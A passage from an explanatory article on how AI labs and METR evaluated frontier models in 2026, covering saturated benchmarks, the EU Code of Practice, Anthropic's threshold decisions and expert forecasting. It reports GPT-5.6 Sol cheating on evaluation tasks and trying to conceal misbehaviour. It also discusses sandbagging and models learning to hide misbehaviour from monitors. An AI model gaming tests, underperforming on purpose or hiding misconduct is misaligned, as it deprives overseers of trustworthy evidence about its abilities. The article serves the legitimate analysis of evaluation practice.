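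METR also has to detect the cheating. It searches with language models, keywords and manual checks, and several people review the suspicious runs. Any cheating they miss counts as success. METR could close the loopholes and run the tasks again, and in January it had already repaired or removed some tasks that were easy to exploit. It also thinks the wording of prompts affects how often models cheat, so clearer instructions might reduce cheating. But a more capable model may find loopholes that its predecessors didn't.

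METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. The suite couldn't support this conclusion, so METR relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, which together suggested that the model was not far beyond its rivals. This argument is weaker than the one for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A trend is a reasonable guide to an ordinary new model, but evaluators test each model partly to find out whether it has departed from the trend.

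### Longer tasks that people have to grade

On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a broader set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage, the new tasks include some that METR estimates would take people far longer than anything in the old suite. Others are more open-ended.

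In one of these tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful when they scored them. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR nevertheless rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

Tasks like these leave current models more room to improve, but they bring back the difficulties of human grading, since other researchers might have found some of the designs useful. It is also unclear whether failing them rules out much, because a model that can run thousands of experiments and keep what works may not need good taste in evaluations to automate AI research. The abilities involved can be uneven. OpenAI reports that its agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs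 and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run and serve its models.

### What the EU code requires

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers the most advanced models, and its requirements for model evaluations include:

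- **Internal validity:** the result is correct for the setting tested and free from faults of method.
- **External validity:** the result is a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test.
- **Reproducibility:** other people can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.
- **Elicitation:** evaluators use up-to-date methods to draw out the model's full ability, at least matching what people who want to misuse it could realistically do, and try to prevent sandbagging.
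- **Time and resources:** qualified teams have enough access, computing power and time. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most risks.
- **Outside evaluators:** independent experts also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched properly and found nobody suitable.

Applying these requirements would have revealed the problem with the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation. METR was an outside evaluator, and OpenAI gave it a version of the model without the usual restrictions, which helps with elicitation. Another team could probably have reproduced all three horizons. But the result lacks internal validity, because it ranges from 11 to 270 hours depending on how cheating is treated.

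The chapter sets no numerical test for whether an evaluation is sufficient. It has no minimum number of tasks, maximum rate of grading errors or required distance between a model's score and the suite's ceiling. The 20 days refer to how long evaluators have, and a team could spend them running a suite that every recent model passes. Developers define their own risk levels and must include a safety margin for uncertainty in their evaluations, but they choose its size.

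A good reason not to write numbers into such a code is that they can quickly go out of date. A requirement for 30 tasks of at least eight hours would have looked strict in early 2025, when METR had 14 such tasks, and would have been too weak by the following spring. The EU could instead make the requirement relative, for example by having a developer show that its suite contains tasks that its model fails but a dangerous model would pass. This is the first step of the rule-out argument, and it still applies as models improve.

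The January 2026 draft from the US standards institute NIST, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, is narrower. It gives voluntary advice on choosing a benchmark for a stated purpose, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. This advice would help an evaluator describe the uncertainty in a score, but the evaluator still has to decide how much uncertainty is acceptable for a particular danger.

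### Anthropic's decisions at the ceiling

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, one of the thresholds in its safety policy. According to the model's system card, Opus 4.6 had reached the ceiling of most of the automated tests, so the tests could no longer rule out that capability. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools.

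Those employees knew both the job and the model, so their answers drew on knowledge that a benchmark score doesn't capture. But they also worked for the company that wanted to release the model. They had probably discussed its weaknesses with one another too, so their 16 answers are closer to one opinion than to 16 independent measurements.

Anthropic has since put more weight on how fast its research is going. It compares the recent growth of its models' benchmark scores with growth in earlier years, rather than measuring what a model can do on a set of tasks. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, gave an estimated speedup of at least 1.5 times. The card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7.

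Between 12 August and 29 October, METR examined Anthropic's internal data. In its report of 5 November, which included models Anthropic had not yet released, METR estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Cotra, speaking only for herself, read the report alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already crossed a higher threshold, "dramatic acceleration".

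If the threshold is a doubling, the interval includes values both above and below it. A developer that acts only on proof of a crossing can call the evidence inconclusive, but one that has to rule out a crossing can't do so unless the whole interval lies below 2. The same data therefore support opposite decisions, depending on who has the burden of proof. For a dangerous capability, that burden should be on the developer, because a false pass is worse than a false alarm.

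Measuring the speed of research avoids the ceiling of a fixed set of tasks, at least until models reach the top scores on the benchmarks behind the index. But this method detects acceleration only after the acceleration has begun, and the cause is hard to isolate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with great uncertainty. The speedup could be an overestimate, because the index consists of easily checked tasks and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, some of Anthropic's staff said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR called these answers very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and one person working faster does not mean the company speeds up by the same amount.

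### Expert judgement and how to test it

When the suite stops being informative, someone still has to make a decision. People who have worked with a model for weeks have seen which mistakes it fails to notice and how much help it needs, which its score leaves out. For its report on Anthropic, METR could combine training data, internal test results and about 15 interviews. An evaluator who refused to use judgement would have to rely on a saturated score or treat every new model as dangerous.

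Critics can object that a verdict of "not yet dangerous" is compatible with almost any result, since evaluators can dismiss a high score by calling the tasks artificial or by discounting it because the model cheated. METR's reasoning about GPT-5.6 Sol is open to a version of this objection. METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's cheating and its attempts to conceal misbehaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It added that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to hide it. The two statements are consistent, because both treat visible misbehaviour as a sign that monitoring works. But they imply that a clean record may not reassure METR, which accepts that an ordinary test before release can't settle whether a model with such a record is safe or merely good at hiding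 misbehaviour.

Outsiders also can't check a judgement when the evidence is secret. Anthropic, which had the right to redact METR's report, removed most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that critics already doubted whether METR could act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR warned readers not to treat its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information.

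Experts can make their judgements falsifiable by attaching numbers and dates to them. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15. By early March, when Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already looked much too conservative. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Both underestimated AI, an error that makes a model look safer than it is. Two cases are not enough to establish a bias, and Naam thinks that forecasters have overestimated AI's performance on real work. But a developer relying on such opinions should at least record how accurate they prove.

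Anthropic could have done this in its February survey by also asking the 16 employees how much faster its research would be going by the autumn. Outsiders could then have compared their answers with METR's figure of 1.9 and had some idea of how far to trust the employees' next verdict.
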